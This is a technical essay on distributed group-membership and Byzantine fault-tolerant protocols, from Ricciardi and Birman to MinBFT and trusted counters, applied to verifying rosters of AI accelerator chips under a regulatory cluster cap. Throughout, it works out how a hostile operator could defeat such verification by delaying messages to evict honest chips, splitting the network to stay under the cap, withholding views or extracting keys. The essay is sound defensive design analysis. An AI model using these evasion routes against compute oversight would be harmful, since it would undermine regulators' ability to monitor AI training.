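Ricciardi and Birman (1991), in *Using Process Groups to Implement Failure Detection in Asynchronous Environments*, assumed no limit on delays, which makes it impossible to tell a crash from a slow network. They therefore based membership on suspected failures. A machine that any member suspects becomes a candidate for removal, and a machine is "correct" if the others have not perceived it to have failed, whatever its real condition.

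Suppose chip 1 is the manager, the member that coordinates changes, and chip 5 stops receiving messages from chip 12. Chip 5 marks chip 12 as faulty, ignores its further messages, and asks the manager to remove it. The manager invites all members to exclude chip 12. Each member cuts off chip 12 and acknowledges the invitation, and the manager then tells them all to install the new view. If chip 12 is alive and receives the invitation, it must quit. In a group of 990, the removal takes at most 2,965 messages.

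The procedure is longer if the members suspect the manager. The most senior remaining member asks the others what they have installed and what they expect to install next. It proposes a view only after a majority has replied, and orders the others to install that view only after a majority has replied to the proposal.

The extra round deals with what Ricciardi and Birman call an invisible commit. The old manager may have ordered view 8 and crashed when only chip 40 had received the order, and chip 40 may have installed view 8 and then crashed too. In that case no surviving chip has received the order, but the next view still has to be consistent with it. The old manager could give the order only after a majority had acknowledged its plan. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one chip will report the plan to the new manager.

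The rules also forbid removing a member without suspecting it, allow a removed machine to return only as a new member, and require every suspicion to lead eventually to the removal of either the suspect or the machine that suspected it.

A removal of this kind on a roster shows only that the group has stopped accepting messages from the chip. Ricciardi and Birman say in a footnote that it makes no difference to their model whether a removed process actually stops running.

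The majority rule also gives less protection than it appears to, because each view needs only a majority of the view before it. An operator could delay one chip's messages until the others removed it, then do the same to the next chip, shrinking the list from 990 chips to two through a series of valid views. Unless removed chips really shut down, in which case the operator has only shut down its own cluster, the final list would leave out 988 working chips.

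### When the network splits

Ricciardi and Birman's protocol provides primary-partition membership, in which at most one part of a divided group may continue. In the 2001 survey's terms, the views form a single sequence, and at least one member of each view also installs the next. In partitionable membership, every part continues with its own view.

Suppose a regulator caps clusters at 600 chips. An operator has 990, and it splits the network that carries the membership messages into parts of 600 and 390. Under primary-partition rules, the larger part has more than the 496 chips needed for a majority, so it installs a new view and continues. The other 390 chips must stop. Under partitionable rules, both parts install valid views, and neither exceeds the cap. If the operator leaves separate cables in place for training data, all 990 chips can still work on the same model.

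Partitionable membership does less harm if the chips only report to a verifier and do not enforce the cap themselves. A verifier who receives both signed views can see that they share no members and add their member counts to get 990. But the operator can withhold the smaller part's view, just as it can withhold a report from a single chip.

Schiper and Ricciardi (1993), in *Virtually-Synchronous Communication Based on a Weak Failure Suspector*, showed that virtually synchronous communication is possible despite crashes and partitions. It needs only a component that reports suspected failures and recoveries, in no particular order. It was harder to settle what partitionable membership should guarantee. One property in the 2001 survey requires that if part of the network stays connected and its failure detection eventually becomes accurate, all members of that part end up with a view that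 lists exactly those members. An operator can keep this guarantee from applying by changing the partition from time to time. Schiper doubted whether the property describes an agreement problem, and wrote that the case for partitionable membership still lacked convincing examples.

### The impossibility theorem of 1996

Ricciardi and Birman believed they had avoided the 1985 theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which rules out guaranteed consensus when delays have no limit and one machine may crash. Membership seemed easier than consensus because the group could disregard a machine that was delaying it, even if that machine had not crashed. Schiper recalls that others also claimed to avoid the theorem, arguing that machines could shut one another down.

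In *On the Impossibility of Group Membership*, Chandra, Hadzilacos and colleagues (1996) proved that no protocol can solve primary-partition membership in an asynchronous system with crash faults, even if the protocol is allowed to remove or kill working machines that others wrongly suspect of having crashed.

A short argument, separate from the paper's own proof, shows how the 1985 theorem applies to membership. Suppose view 7 is in force, and every chip has asked for the removal of either chip 12 or chip 13. A useful protocol should meet three conditions:

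- As long as at most one chip really crashes, some chip eventually installs view 8.
- No two chips ever install different versions of view 8.
- View 8 drops chip 12 if every chip asked for that, and chip 13 if every chip asked for that.

If 0 stands for "drop chip 12" and 1 for "drop chip 13", the protocol has to choose between 0 and 1. Both outcomes must be possible, some chip must decide, and no two chips may decide differently. Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee all three conditions.

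The 1985 theorem still applies when the chips can kill a silent machine. Killing seems to help because the proof relies on not knowing whether a silent machine is dead or slow, and a killed machine is known to be dead. But a kill order is a message, and a chip that obeys it is running a program with the instruction "when this message arrives, do nothing more". The theorem covers every deterministic program, including those with this instruction. The chips would also have to agree on which chip to kill, which is as hard as agreeing on which one to drop.

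Ricciardi and Birman's protocol can shut down an entire group even when no chip has crashed. Suppose every message in a group of three working chips is delayed until each chip suspects the other two. Chip 1, the manager, tries to remove a suspect, fails to get replies from a majority and quits, as the rules require. Chip 2 tries to take over, also fails to reach a majority and quits, and so does chip 3. No chip installs a contradictory list at any point. Ricciardi and Birman promise progress only if the members do not perceive a majority to have failed during a change, and an asynchronous network can always create that perception.

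The same argument applies to a roster of any items, not only chips. Schiper and Toueg later defined this more general problem in *From Set Membership to Group Membership*, where machines maintain an agreed set of any items, and group membership is the special case in which the items are the machines. Even if the chips knew exactly which of them were working, they would therefore still need a way to agree on what to put on the roster.

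### Four replies

Some of the trouble came from the specifications. *On the Formal Specification of Group Membership Services* (Anceaume, Charron-Bost and colleagues, 1995) examined the two most cited. It found that one had errors in its formal definitions and allowed undesirable behaviour, and that useless protocols could satisfy the other. Schiper reports that Ricciardi and Birman's specification turned out to be flawed. The run in which all three chips quit seems to satisfy that specification, because a group with no working members has an empty view and every suspect is outside that view.

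Franceschetti and Bruck (1999), in *A Possible Solution to the Impossible Membership Problem*, proposed a weaker specification. It requires each machine's sequence of views to form a consistent history, so that programs can put failures and recoveries in order. They gave an algorithm that meets it in an asynchronous system with crashes. In a second paper, *On the Possibility of Group Membership Protocols* (2000), they identified the main assumptions behind the 1996 proof and again described their specification as weaker but not trivial. A consistent history could help a verifier determine whether chip 12 left before or after chip 40 arrived, but it does not show that the latest view is up to date.

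A third reply adds information about failures. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, by Chandra and Toueg, gives each machine a failure detector, a local module that lists the machines it currently suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong and may change. Chandra and Toueg describe detectors by their completeness, or how reliably they suspect crashed machines, and their accuracy, or how well they avoid suspecting working ones. They show that consensus is possible even with detectors that make infinitely many mistakes.

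One sufficient detector guarantees that every working chip eventually suspects every crashed chip for good, and that after some unknown moment there is at least one working chip that no chip suspects. The other working chips may still be suspected from time to time. This is enough because the chips can take turns as coordinator. In each round the coordinator tries to get a majority to accept a value, and if the others suspect it, they move on to the next chip. Eventually the chip that no chip suspects becomes coordinator, and that round succeeds. Schiper credits Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg with proving that no weaker detector is sufficient.

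Chips with such detectors can maintain a roster by running consensus on the contents of view 8, then view 9, and so on. If a majority of the chips are working, this comes close to what Cristian had asked for. The lists never contradict one another, and the protocol makes progress once the network behaves well enough for the detectors to work as specified. The detectors make agreement possible but don't guarantee that the list is correct, so an agreed list may still leave out a working chip.

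Lin and Hadzilacos applied the same approach to membership itself in *Asynchronous Group Membership with Oracles* (1999). Their oracle, like a failure detector, gives the machines information that they cannot get by exchanging messages.

Failure detectors still depend on assumptions about timing. If machines could build one good enough for consensus in an asynchronous network, they could solve consensus there, which is impossible by the 1985 theorem. A hostile operator can attack the timing assumption by delaying the messages of whichever chip is coordinator. The other chips suspect it and move on to a new coordinator, whose messages the operator then delays. No chip ever stays free of suspicion, so the detector's second guarantee fails.

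Schiper, in a last reply, questions whether systems need agreed membership at all. Processes can reach consensus even when they suspect different members of having failed, so he calls it overkill to use group membership as the basis for agreeing on message order, and suggests building membership on top of ordered broadcast instead. This gives database designers a good reason to avoid the membership problem, because a database needs the member list only to keep its copies consistent, but a verifier can't avoid it in the same way because it needs the list itself.

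### What a clock and a deadline restore

If chips maintain their own roster, the 1996 theorem means there is no guarantee that the next view will ever appear unless message delays are limited. In principle, an operator with full control of the network could keep the chips at view 7 forever by delaying messages, without losing any. The logs would show only a slow network, though in practice cutting the connection would be simpler.

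The theorem, like the other limits on agreement, doesn't apply to a verifier that writes the list alone. Ricciardi and Birman observe that if the manager never fails, their simple two-round protocol survives the failure of every other member and needs no majority. A verifier could take the manager's role on a machine outside the operator's control. If 989 of the 990 declared chips stopped responding, the verifier could still issue a correct list of the chips that had responded.

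The verifier also has a clock. Suppose it sends every declared chip a fresh challenge each hour and allows one minute for the reply. A chip that fails immediately after answering then stays on the list for at most 61 minutes, which is the kind of guarantee Cristian's protocols offer. However, the operator can make a working chip miss the deadline, so the verifier's list shows which chips answered in time, rather than which are working, as Cristian's does.

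The expiring views suggested earlier for the chips' own protocol can also stop a chip from computing after it has left the verifier's list. Suppose a chip may compute only while it holds a signed view less than two hours old. It includes its own random number in each request for a view and counts the two hours from the request, so the operator gains no extra computing time by storing the verifier's answer and delivering it later. If the chip's clock may run up to one per cent slow, the verifier waits two hours and 72 seconds. It can then treat a chip it has dropped as stopped, whether the chip burned out, lost power or lost its connection. Cristian used a milder version of this method, in which a program shuts itself down when it notices it has missed a deadline.

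Expiry achieves what Ricciardi and Birman wanted from killing. An operator could block a kill order, but blocking messages does not prevent expiry, because a view expires unless a new one arrives. However, an honest operator whose link to the verifier fails for three hours loses the use of the whole cluster until the link returns. A longer expiry time reduces that risk but lets a chip that has left the roster keep computing for longer.

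The same rule would also stop chips 991 to 1,000, which the operator never declared, because they could not start without a view that names them. The operator would therefore gain nothing by hiding them. But this works only if the manufacturer built the rule into the chips and the operator cannot remove it or slow the clock. Ten accelerators of an older model without the rule would still run and would appear in no view.

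## 1994 to 2020: membership protocols for groups with lying members

The membership protocols described so far accept every message from a member as true, so anyone who stole the manager's key could split the group. Starting in 1994, researchers built protocols that keep the membership list consistent even when some members lie.

### Rampart

*Secure group membership protocol* (Reiter, 1994) describes what appears to be the first published membership protocol for groups with lying members. The protocol became part of Rampart, a toolkit from AT&T Bell Laboratories for building services such as key distribution. In these services, several servers do the same work and clients take a vote on the answers, so the service can survive a break-in at some of its servers.

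Each member has a private key and can check the others' signatures. A view with n members tolerates f faulty ones, whether crashed or lying, where f is (n − 1)/3 rounded down. Each view differs from the previous one by a single member.

A group of ten chips tolerates three faulty ones. Suppose some of the ten stop hearing from chip 7. The removal then works as follows, according to Reiter's description and the summary by Subraveti, Tanaraksiritavorn and Mishra, in *Flexible Intrusion Tolerant Group Membership Protocol*:

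1. Each chip that has waited too long for chip 7 requests its removal, and repeats the request in later views until one of the two has left the group.
2. Once four chips have made the request, the manager suggests a view without chip 7. Three liars cannot make four requests, so at least one honest chip must support the removal.
3. The members adopt the new view through a three-phase commit, a standard procedure for getting a group to accept a change in three stages.
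4. If chip 7 was healthy all along, it has to apply to join again.

New arrivals could prevent a removal. If three chips joined before the removal went through, the group would have 13 members and need five requests, so the original four would no longer be enough. Rampart therefore adds nobody to a view unless at least one honest member has allowed additions, so the honest members can keep newcomers out until the removal is complete.

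The limit of one third comes from how the members confirm a message. In Rampart's basic procedure, described in Reiter's *Secure Agreement Protocols* (1994), the sender gives its message to all ten chips. Each chip signs the first version it receives and returns the signature. The sender collects seven signatures and passes them on, and no chip accepts the message without them.

Any two sets of seven chips out of ten have at least four chips in common. At most three of those four are liars, so at least one honest chip belongs to both sets. Honest chips sign only one version, so two contradictory messages can't both get seven signatures. If there could be four liars, the sender could count on only six signatures, because the liars might stay silent. Two sets of six may have only two chips in common, and both could be liars. In general, two sets of n − f members share at least n − 2f members.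 That overlap must be larger than f to guarantee that it includes an honest member, so n must be larger than 3f.

Like Ricciardi and Birman, Reiter assumed no limit on message delays and hoped to avoid the 1985 impossibility theorem by removing unresponsive members. The 1996 theorem ruled this out. In practice Rampart relies on timeouts, which an attacker who can delay messages can exploit.

### How eviction lowers the limit

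Rampart recalculates f, the number of lying members it can tolerate, for every view. When a group shrinks from ten members to nine, f drops from three to two. If a group of ten already contains three liars, an attacker can put it over the limit by getting one honest member evicted, without corrupting anyone else.

The table applies Reiter's formulas to a group with three liars as it loses honest members one at a time.

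| Members | Liars tolerated | Requests to start a removal | Signatures to accept a message | What the three liars can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Neither start a removal alone nor block a decision |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Start removals alone, or block decisions by staying silent |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | The same |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Also get honest members to accept contradictory messages |

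Consistency holds through the first two evictions but fails at the third, which leaves seven members. The three liars can then show one message to two of the honest chips and a contradictory message to the other two. Each message can collect five signatures, two from the honest chips that saw it and three from the liars.

Larger groups have the same weakness. A group of the 990 declared chips tolerates 329 faulty ones, so an operator holding 300 stolen keys is within the limit. Starting a removal takes 330 requests. The operator can send 300 with the stolen keys and get the other 30 by delaying the victim's messages to 30 honest chips. After 90 such removals, the group has 900 members and tolerates 299 faulty ones, so the operator can start further removals with the stolen keys alone.

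Reiter acknowledged that corrupt members could get honest ones removed by attacking the network to delay messages until an honest member seemed unreachable. Delaying messages takes an outside attacker some effort, but an operator that runs the network can do it by changing a setting.

SecureRing, described in *The SecureRing group communication system* (Kihlstrom, Moser and Melliar-Smith, 2001), has the same difficulty. Its members form a ring and pass round a token, a message whose holder may broadcast. The token carries fingerprints of the holder's messages, so members can detect a holder that equivocates. Each member also keeps a list of those it suspects of lying. When something goes wrong, the members try to agree on a new ring. According to *Secure Multicast Protocols for Group Communication* (Moser and Melliar-Smith, 2001), the protocol eliminates any machine that fails to agree within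 a fixed time. An honest machine that is delayed past that time is therefore eliminated too.

Waiting longer before removing members would protect honest ones but give liars more time to do damage. Subraveti and colleagues had found in earlier work that it takes much longer for a third of the group to suspect a compromised member than for the first member to do so. They proposed suspending a suspect as soon as one member raises the alarm and the current leader consents. The others then ignore the suspect's messages, and either remove it once more than a third of the group agrees or reinstate it if the evidence doesn't arrive. A suspended chip would keep its place in the view, so a false alarm would not lower f. But the group would have to do without the chip during the suspension, and an operator who kept up the delay could still get it removed.

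### Worm-IT and its private network

Correia, Neves and colleagues (2007), in *Worm-IT*, noticed that Rampart and SecureRing depend on one member at a time to make progress. In Rampart this is the manager, and in SecureRing it is the token holder. If that member stops or misbehaves, the others must detect the failure and replace it, which requires a timeout. A long timeout leaves the group idle after every real failure, but a short one lets an attacker get an honest manager evicted by delaying it. The eviction also brings the group closer to the limit on how many liars it can tolerate.

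Worm-IT avoids the need to choose a timeout for the manager by giving every machine a small protected part and connecting these parts through a private network. Correia and colleagues assume that the protected parts are secure, fail only by crashing, and exchange messages within a known time. They assume very little about the rest of the system, where hosts can lie and messages can take any length of time.

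The protected parts do little work. Their main service gets the members to agree on a short value of fixed size, such as a hash, which is a fingerprint of a longer message:

1. The members exchange the long messages over the ordinary network.
2. Each member submits a hash to its own protected part before a set deadline.
3. The protected parts combine the hashes by a fixed rule, for example by choosing the one that most members submitted.
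4. Within a known time, every member can collect the same result, together with a record of who submitted the winning value and who submitted anything at all.

A lying member can't delay the decision by staying silent, because the protected parts proceed without that member at the deadline. No member has a special role, so the group doesn't need to detect and replace a faulty manager. The 1985 theorem doesn't apply, because one part of the system has a known limit on delay.

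The limit of one third remains, because the protected parts guarantee that everyone gets the same result but don't check whether the submitted values are true. Worm-IT requires contributions from 2f + 1 members before it changes the view. In a group of ten, that means seven contributions, of which at most three are false, so most are honest. If four members could be liars, the group could rely on hearing from only six, and four of those six might be lying. Waiting for more contributions wouldn't help, because on the ordinary network the group can't tell a slow honest member from a silent liar.

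An attacker can also still get honest members evicted. Worm-IT uses primary-partition membership, so if an attacker cuts three honest members off from a group of ten, the remaining group of seven tolerates two lying members instead of three.

For AI chips, the private network is the hardest part to provide. The prototype used a separate Ethernet cable, and Correia and colleagues considered such a network secure if it was short, closed and inside the premises of a single institution. In an operator's data centre, that institution is the party under inspection. Encryption would keep the operator from altering the messages, but the operator could still unplug the cable, and the network could then no longer guarantee delivery within a known time. A verifier could install and guard the private network instead. That would probably be practical for a few hundred servers in one building, but it would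 require a permanent physical presence, which signed reports from each chip don't.

### Joining and leaving without consensus

Rampart, SecureRing and Worm-IT are designed to make every honest member install the same next view. Later researchers asked how much a group could do without agreeing on its membership. One result was a dynamic version of reliable broadcast, which aims to deliver the same message to all honest members. Processes can join and leave while messages are in transit. If an honest process delivers a message, every other honest process eventually delivers it too, unless it had already asked to leave. This works with no limit on delays and without the processes ever agreeing on exactly who is in the group.

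*Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures* (Kuznetsov and Tonkikh, 2020) gave a general method for changing the set of servers that holds some shared data. The method represents a configuration as a set of changes, such as "add chip 1001" or "remove chip 12". The current members are those that the set adds and doesn't remove. Changes are never deleted from the set, so a removed chip can return only under a new identifier.

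If one party proposes adding chip 1001 while another proposes removing chip 12, consensus would force the group to choose which change comes next. Kuznetsov and Tonkikh use a weaker form of agreement, called lattice agreement, in which the parties may end up with different sets of changes, as long as one of any two sets contains the other. One party may have only the addition while the other has both changes, but if one has only the addition, the other can't have only the removal.

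To get this result, each party sends its proposal to the servers, and each server replies with all the proposals it has seen. A party that learns of a new proposal merges it with its own and asks again. It stops when more than two thirds of the servers return the same set. Any two groups of that size share an honest server, so if two parties both finish, at least one has learned of the other's proposal. The process is sure to finish only if new proposals eventually stop arriving for long enough.

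Old configurations are also a problem because a party that has been offline for a month may contact servers that left the group long ago and have since been hacked. Kuznetsov and Tonkikh therefore give each server a signing key that it can move forward but not back. Before a new configuration takes over, enough of the old servers destroy their old keys that the old group can no longer produce a valid result. On a roster, this would stop someone who extracted the keys of discarded chips from forging a decision by a view those chips once belonged to. It works only if the chips were still honest when they were told to destroy their keys.

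Somebody also has to authorise each change. A panel of administrators can do this, with a fixed number required to sign. With five administrators and three required signatures, the system survives the theft of two keys or the loss of two. Alternatively, the servers can check each request themselves and sign those that look reasonable. Both methods require that fewer than one third of the members be faulty in every configuration still in use, and in every configuration that any combination of pending changes could produce.

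This approach suits a log of arrivals and departures, because any two versions of the log can be put in order, but it is less suited to enforcing a cap on cluster size. Suppose the cap is 500 chips, the group has 499, and two parties each propose adding a different chip. Either proposal is acceptable alone, but lattice agreement would merge them into a group of 501. Guaranteeing that exactly one succeeds would require consensus, which the method was designed to avoid.

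### Whether chips fail independently

All these protocols assume that fewer than a third of the members are faulty, which is plausible mainly when members fail independently. Correia and colleagues concede that this is "not obvious" when an intelligent attacker causes the faults and the machines may all have the same weaknesses.

The protection a protocol gives depends on whether chips fail independently. Suppose each of the 990 declared chips has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. If they fail independently, about 99 will be compromised, give or take ten or twenty, and the chance of reaching 330 is negligible. If instead the only danger is a single flaw in the firmware they all run, and the operator has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the expected number is still 99, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 990 are compromised at once. Neither a protocol that tolerates 329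 liars nor one that tolerates 800 would give any protection in that case.

The usual remedy is diversity, and Correia and colleagues suggest giving each machine different code, a different operating system and different passwords. One way to get different code is to have several teams write the same program independently. Diversity makes sense for a bank with ten servers and an outside attacker, who would have to find a different way into each one.

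It is hard to apply to a cluster of accelerators. The 1,000 chips in the running example share one design, manufacturer and firmware version, so a method that extracts the key from chip 1 will probably work on chip 2 as well. The operator also chooses the hosts' software and passwords, so varying them does not hinder it. Because the operator has all the chips, it can practise on one for as long as it likes and then repeat the attack on the rest.

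An operator may not need to extract a key to exceed Rampart's limit. Crashed members count towards it, so switching off 330 of the 990 chips at once is enough. The remaining 660 chips are one short of the 661 signatures needed to accept a message, so the group stalls, though it doesn't produce a false list.

The work an attack requires can restore some independence between chip failures. If extracting a key means opening the chip and working on it for a week in a laboratory, then extracting 330 keys takes about 330 times as much work as extracting one, and the one-third limit roughly determines how much work the operator has to do. A software flaw that the operator can exploit over the network doesn't require this work for each chip. The protocols treat the two attacks identically, so a designer who wants to rely on the limit has to know which kind the hardware is exposed to. Otherwise the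 designer has to drop the assumption of independence and limit the number of whole groups of machines that can fail together.

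## 2007 to 2026: trusted hardware that prevents contradictory statements

Rampart needs any two sets of signers to share an honest member, because a dishonest member of both could sign contradictory messages. If no chip could sign contradictory messages, any shared member would be enough, even a dishonest one. Worm-IT's protected parts needed their own private network. From 2007, researchers looked for a protected part that could prevent the signing of contradictory messages over any network.

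### A log that the host cannot rewrite

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, proposed giving each machine a small trusted log. The host can add entries but cannot change old ones. Entry n holds a value x and a fingerprint of the log so far:

dₙ = h(n ‖ x ‖ dₙ₋₁)

Here h is the hash function that produces the fingerprint, and ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. If two logs skip no numbers and have the same fingerprint at entry 57, they contain the same 57 entries.

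Suppose chip 1 has such a log and has to announce a new member list.

1. The host adds the hash of the announcement to the log, which gives it the next free number, 57.
2. The log signs a certificate that entry 57 holds this hash.
3. The host sends out the announcement with the certificate, and the other chips ignore any announcement that lacks one.

Anyone else who asks for entry 57 gets the same hash. A verifier can also send a nonce and ask for the end of the log. The reply contains the latest entry and the nonce under one signature, so the host cannot hide recent entries by presenting an old certificate.

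Chun and colleagues added the log to PBFT, Castro and Liskov's protocol for keeping copies of a service consistent as long as fewer than a third of the machines lie. In one variant, machines log only the requests they have carried out. With 1,000 machines, of which up to 333 lie, it works like PBFT. If 334 to 666 lie, it may stop, but clients still never accept contradictory answers. This is because a client waits for 667 matching answers, at least one of which must come from an honest machine. Any two sets of 667 machines also share at least 334, each of which can have only one log entry per request number. In the other variant, machines log every message they send each other, and a group of 1,000 can then tolerate 499 lying machines without stopping, the same number as for crashes.

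A file server running on the second variant had about 4 per cent more overhead than one running on ordinary PBFT. The log in this test was ordinary software, and Chun and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious owner could have rewritten it. They distinguished such an owner from an honest one whose software an intruder has compromised, and compared five places to put the log, including a separate virtual machine. Of the five, only dedicated hardware and a service run by somebody else withstand a malicious owner.

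### A counter and a key

A log takes up storage, which is expensive to protect inside a chip. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces the trusted part to little more than a signing key and a counter that never decreases. The host supplies the hash of a message and a new counter value. The device checks that the new value is not below the current one, signs the hash together with the old and new values, and updates the counter.

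If the counter moves from 41 to 42, the certificate covers the number 42. If it then jumps to 50, the next certificate covers 43 to 50. No two certificates cover the same number. The log can sit on the host's ordinary disk because the host can lose an entry but cannot replace it. If the host supplies the current value again, the device certifies that value without advancing the counter. Including a verifier's nonce in the message shows that this certificate is fresh.

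The design is nearly minimal. Levin and colleagues show that a device that signs n messages needs at least log₂ n bits of memory, or about 20 bits for a million messages. With less memory, it would have to be in the same state before signing two different messages, so it would have no record of the earlier one when it signed the later one.

Whether a counter prevents deception also depends on what its numbers represent. Levin and colleagues give an example from BitTorrent, a network whose users swap pieces of a file. Suppose the counter shows how many pieces a user has received, and the user signs a list of them at each step. After receiving piece a, a dishonest user signs "one piece: a". After also receiving b and c, the same user signs "two pieces: b and c" for the people who sent them. The second list omits piece a, but the user has not reused a number. Requiring every certificate to include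 the latest piece received prevents this.

A roster has the same weakness if it is numbered by its count of chips. An operator could have a roster of 990 chips signed for one verifier, then add two chips, leave out one of the original 990, and have the resulting roster of 991 signed for another verifier.

### MinBFT and the missing number

MinBFT is a protocol built around such a counter. Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe it in full, having first presented it in a 2008 technical report, *Minimal Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Its trusted part adds exactly one to the counter for each message it signs. With five machines, two of which may lie, a request goes through as follows:

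1. The client sends the request to all five machines.
2. The current leader's trusted part gives it a number, say 57, and the leader sends the numbered request to the others.
3. Each machine checks the certificate and sends everyone a confirmation, numbered by its own counter.
4. A machine carries out the request once three machines have confirmed it.
5. The client accepts an answer once three machines have given it.

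At least one of any three machines is honest, and the leader cannot assign the number 57 to two different requests. A group of 2f + 1 machines can therefore tolerate f dishonest machines. The leader can still ignore a request, so the machines need a timeout after which they replace the leader.

MinBFT requires each machine to process a sender's messages in order, without gaps. Unique numbers alone would still let a liar send one statement as number 57 to half the group and a contradictory statement as number 58 to the other half. Under MinBFT's rule, the machines that received only number 58 set it aside until they have number 57, so either everyone processes both statements in the same order, or the liar's later messages have no effect.

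### Why signatures matter as well

*On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) proved that preventing contradictory statements does not by itself lower the number of machines needed for agreement in an asynchronous network. Chun and colleagues and Levin and colleagues had given the impression that it did. Agreement still needs more than 3f machines unless the machines can also show one another signed messages that anybody can check.

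Their proof can be restated for 999 chips in three groups of 333. Chip 1 in the first group announces that it is staying in the cluster. The chips in the middle group lie, telling the last group that chip 1 announced it was leaving. The network delays all messages between the first and last groups. The last group cannot wait for these messages, because the first group might have crashed after telling only the middle group, in which case the protocol would require the last group to accept the middle group's report. So the last group records chip 1 as leaving while chip 1 records itself as staying. No lying chip has contradicted itself, because each has sent the same false report throughout.

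With transferable signatures, the last group could demand chip 1's signed announcement, and the liars would have none to show. But signatures without counters also fail, because liars in the middle can sign different statements for each side, as in the older argument. Clement and colleagues show that counters and transferable signatures together can convert a protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f liars, with the same number of machines and messages.

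In the conversion, every message carries a counter value and the signed messages that led to it. The receiver runs a copy of the sender's program from the beginning on those inputs and checks that it produces the same output. It then checks each input the same way. A lying machine can then send only what an honest machine in its position could have sent. Clement and colleagues concede that this is impractical as it stands, because each machine replays almost the whole system.

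*Revisiting the Power of Non-Equivocation in Distributed Protocols* (Ben-David, Chan and Shi, 2022) returned to the subject a decade later. One limit of the conversion is that it treats each machine as a program whose state and inputs determine its next step. The 1985 impossibility theorem applies to such programs, and letting machines flip coins is one way around it. But a dishonest machine could then choose whichever result suited it, and a replay would not reveal the choice. The protocol in *Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025) generates its random numbers inside the trusted hardware, where the host cannot choose them.

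Replay cannot check facts from outside the system either. If chip 5 reports that it has heard nothing from chip 12, the other chips can confirm that removing chip 12 is the right response to that report, but not that chip 12 was silent. If a host discards chip 12's messages before they reach chip 5, the report is accurate even though chip 12 was sending. The conversion therefore gives no protection against the evictions that Rampart was vulnerable to.

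### What a counter cannot get through a divided network

Trusted logs and counters are also weaker than some other kinds of trusted hardware. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) compares them with shared memory in which each machine has a slot that all the machines can read but only its owner can change.

Suppose two working machines each write a message to their own slot in shared memory and then read the other's slot. Whichever writes second will find the first one's message, so at least one machine always receives the other's message. Ben-David and Nayak call this property unidirectional communication. Logs and counters cannot provide it once a group has to tolerate two or more faulty machines, because the network may delay every message between two chips, and each then has to proceed without the other's message, as though the other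 had crashed. Shared memory can also do everything that a log or counter can, so it is more powerful than either, and a network with a known limit on delay is more powerful still.

By this ranking, a shared board would be more useful in a cluster than a counter in every chip, but only if the operator could not cut chips off from it. Even if a verifier ran the board on its own machines, the operator could still block the route to it.

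Ben-David and Nayak also point out that 2f + 1 machines are enough only for weak agreement, where the group may settle on a value proposed by a faulty machine. Strong agreement accepts only values proposed by correct machines, and it needs more than 3f machines in an asynchronous or partially synchronous network, even with trusted hardware. A group of 1,000 chips with counters could therefore agree on one signed announcement even if 499 of them were faulty. But if the chips vote on whether chip 12 has died, and the result has to match what some correct chip observed, the limit goes back to 333 faulty chips.

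### Turning lies into silence

A chip with a working counter can still send the same false message to everyone. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine* distinguishes equivocation from what it calls evasion, which is sending a message that the sender could not have derived from the messages it received. A chip that receives readings of 400 and 500 units and reports a total of 700 to everyone has evaded without equivocating. According to the paper, evasion is harder to detect than equivocation when the network is not synchronous.

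A more thorough remedy is to protect the whole program. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can run code without the host being able to read or alter it. *Securing Distributed Business Process Model Execution* (Madsen, 2023) shows how such an environment can turn Byzantine faults into omission faults in any distributed algorithm. It applies this to companies that carry out a joint process and might lie about which steps they have taken. If the code that adds up the readings runs inside the protected area, the host cannot obtain a signed total of 700 and can only drop messages going in or out.

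This supports the earlier conclusion that chips should run their membership protocol inside the protected part. However, Madsen assumed a synchronous network with reliable channels, and a hostile data centre operator who controls the cables may provide neither.

Madsen observes that a participant can also equivocate without lying, by contacting only some of the partners it should contact. An operator might let chip 995 report to one verifier and block its reports to another. The chip's statements would all be true, but the verifiers would disagree about whether it was present.

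Leinweber and Hartenstein assume more goodwill. Their "Not eXactly Byzantine" model describes a federation of at most a few dozen operators, such as transport companies that jointly record when passengers check in and out. Fewer than half of the machines may misbehave towards one another. But the model assumes that operators do not attack their own trusted hardware or tamper with the application, and that they allow the network long enough calm periods for maintenance. Leinweber and Hartenstein defend these assumptions for heavily regulated members, whose customers would notice manipulation and could have it corrected.

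The model does not suit the chips, because the operator of a cluster might well attack its own hardware and nobody outside would notice a missing chip. It might suit allied verifiers who keep a shared record and mainly fear break-ins. Rival states would probably not accept the assumption about one another's hardware.

### What a smaller group gives up

Gupta and colleagues argued in 2023 that protocols with 2f + 1 machines give up too much to save f machines, and Bessani and colleagues defended these protocols. Part of the dispute is about speed. The faster-looking variant by Chun and colleagues, which tolerates 499 faulty machines in 1,000, makes correct machines handle one request at a time, and MinBFT has to process each sender's messages in order. Leinweber and Hartenstein reject the claim that trusted components hinder parallel work. In their tests with ten machines and empty requests,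 their protocol handled 700,000 requests a second and MinBFT handled 100,000. Most of that lead came from letting clients trust a single answer. When clients waited for matching answers from a majority, their protocol handled 150,000 requests a second and MinBFT handled 100,000.

When the operator is hostile, the more serious drawback is how much depends on the trusted parts. With working counters, the 990 declared chips can tolerate 494 faulty chips and need 496 signatures for a decision, so two sets of 496 may have only two chips in common. An operator that has extracted the keys of two chips can divide the other 988 into halves of 494 and delay all messages between them. Each half, together with the two compromised chips, reaches 496 signatures, and the halves install contradictory member lists.

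A protocol that uses the one-third rule needs 661 signatures. Two sets of that size share at least 332 chips, so the operator would need 332 compromised keys to split the group. The counters raise the number of hostile hosts the group can survive from 329 to 494, but lower the number of broken chips that can split it from 332 to two. This calculation follows from the group sizes and does not come from either side of the dispute. It suggests that an inspected cluster should keep the larger quorum and use the counters as an extra safeguard, unless the designers are very sure of the hardware.

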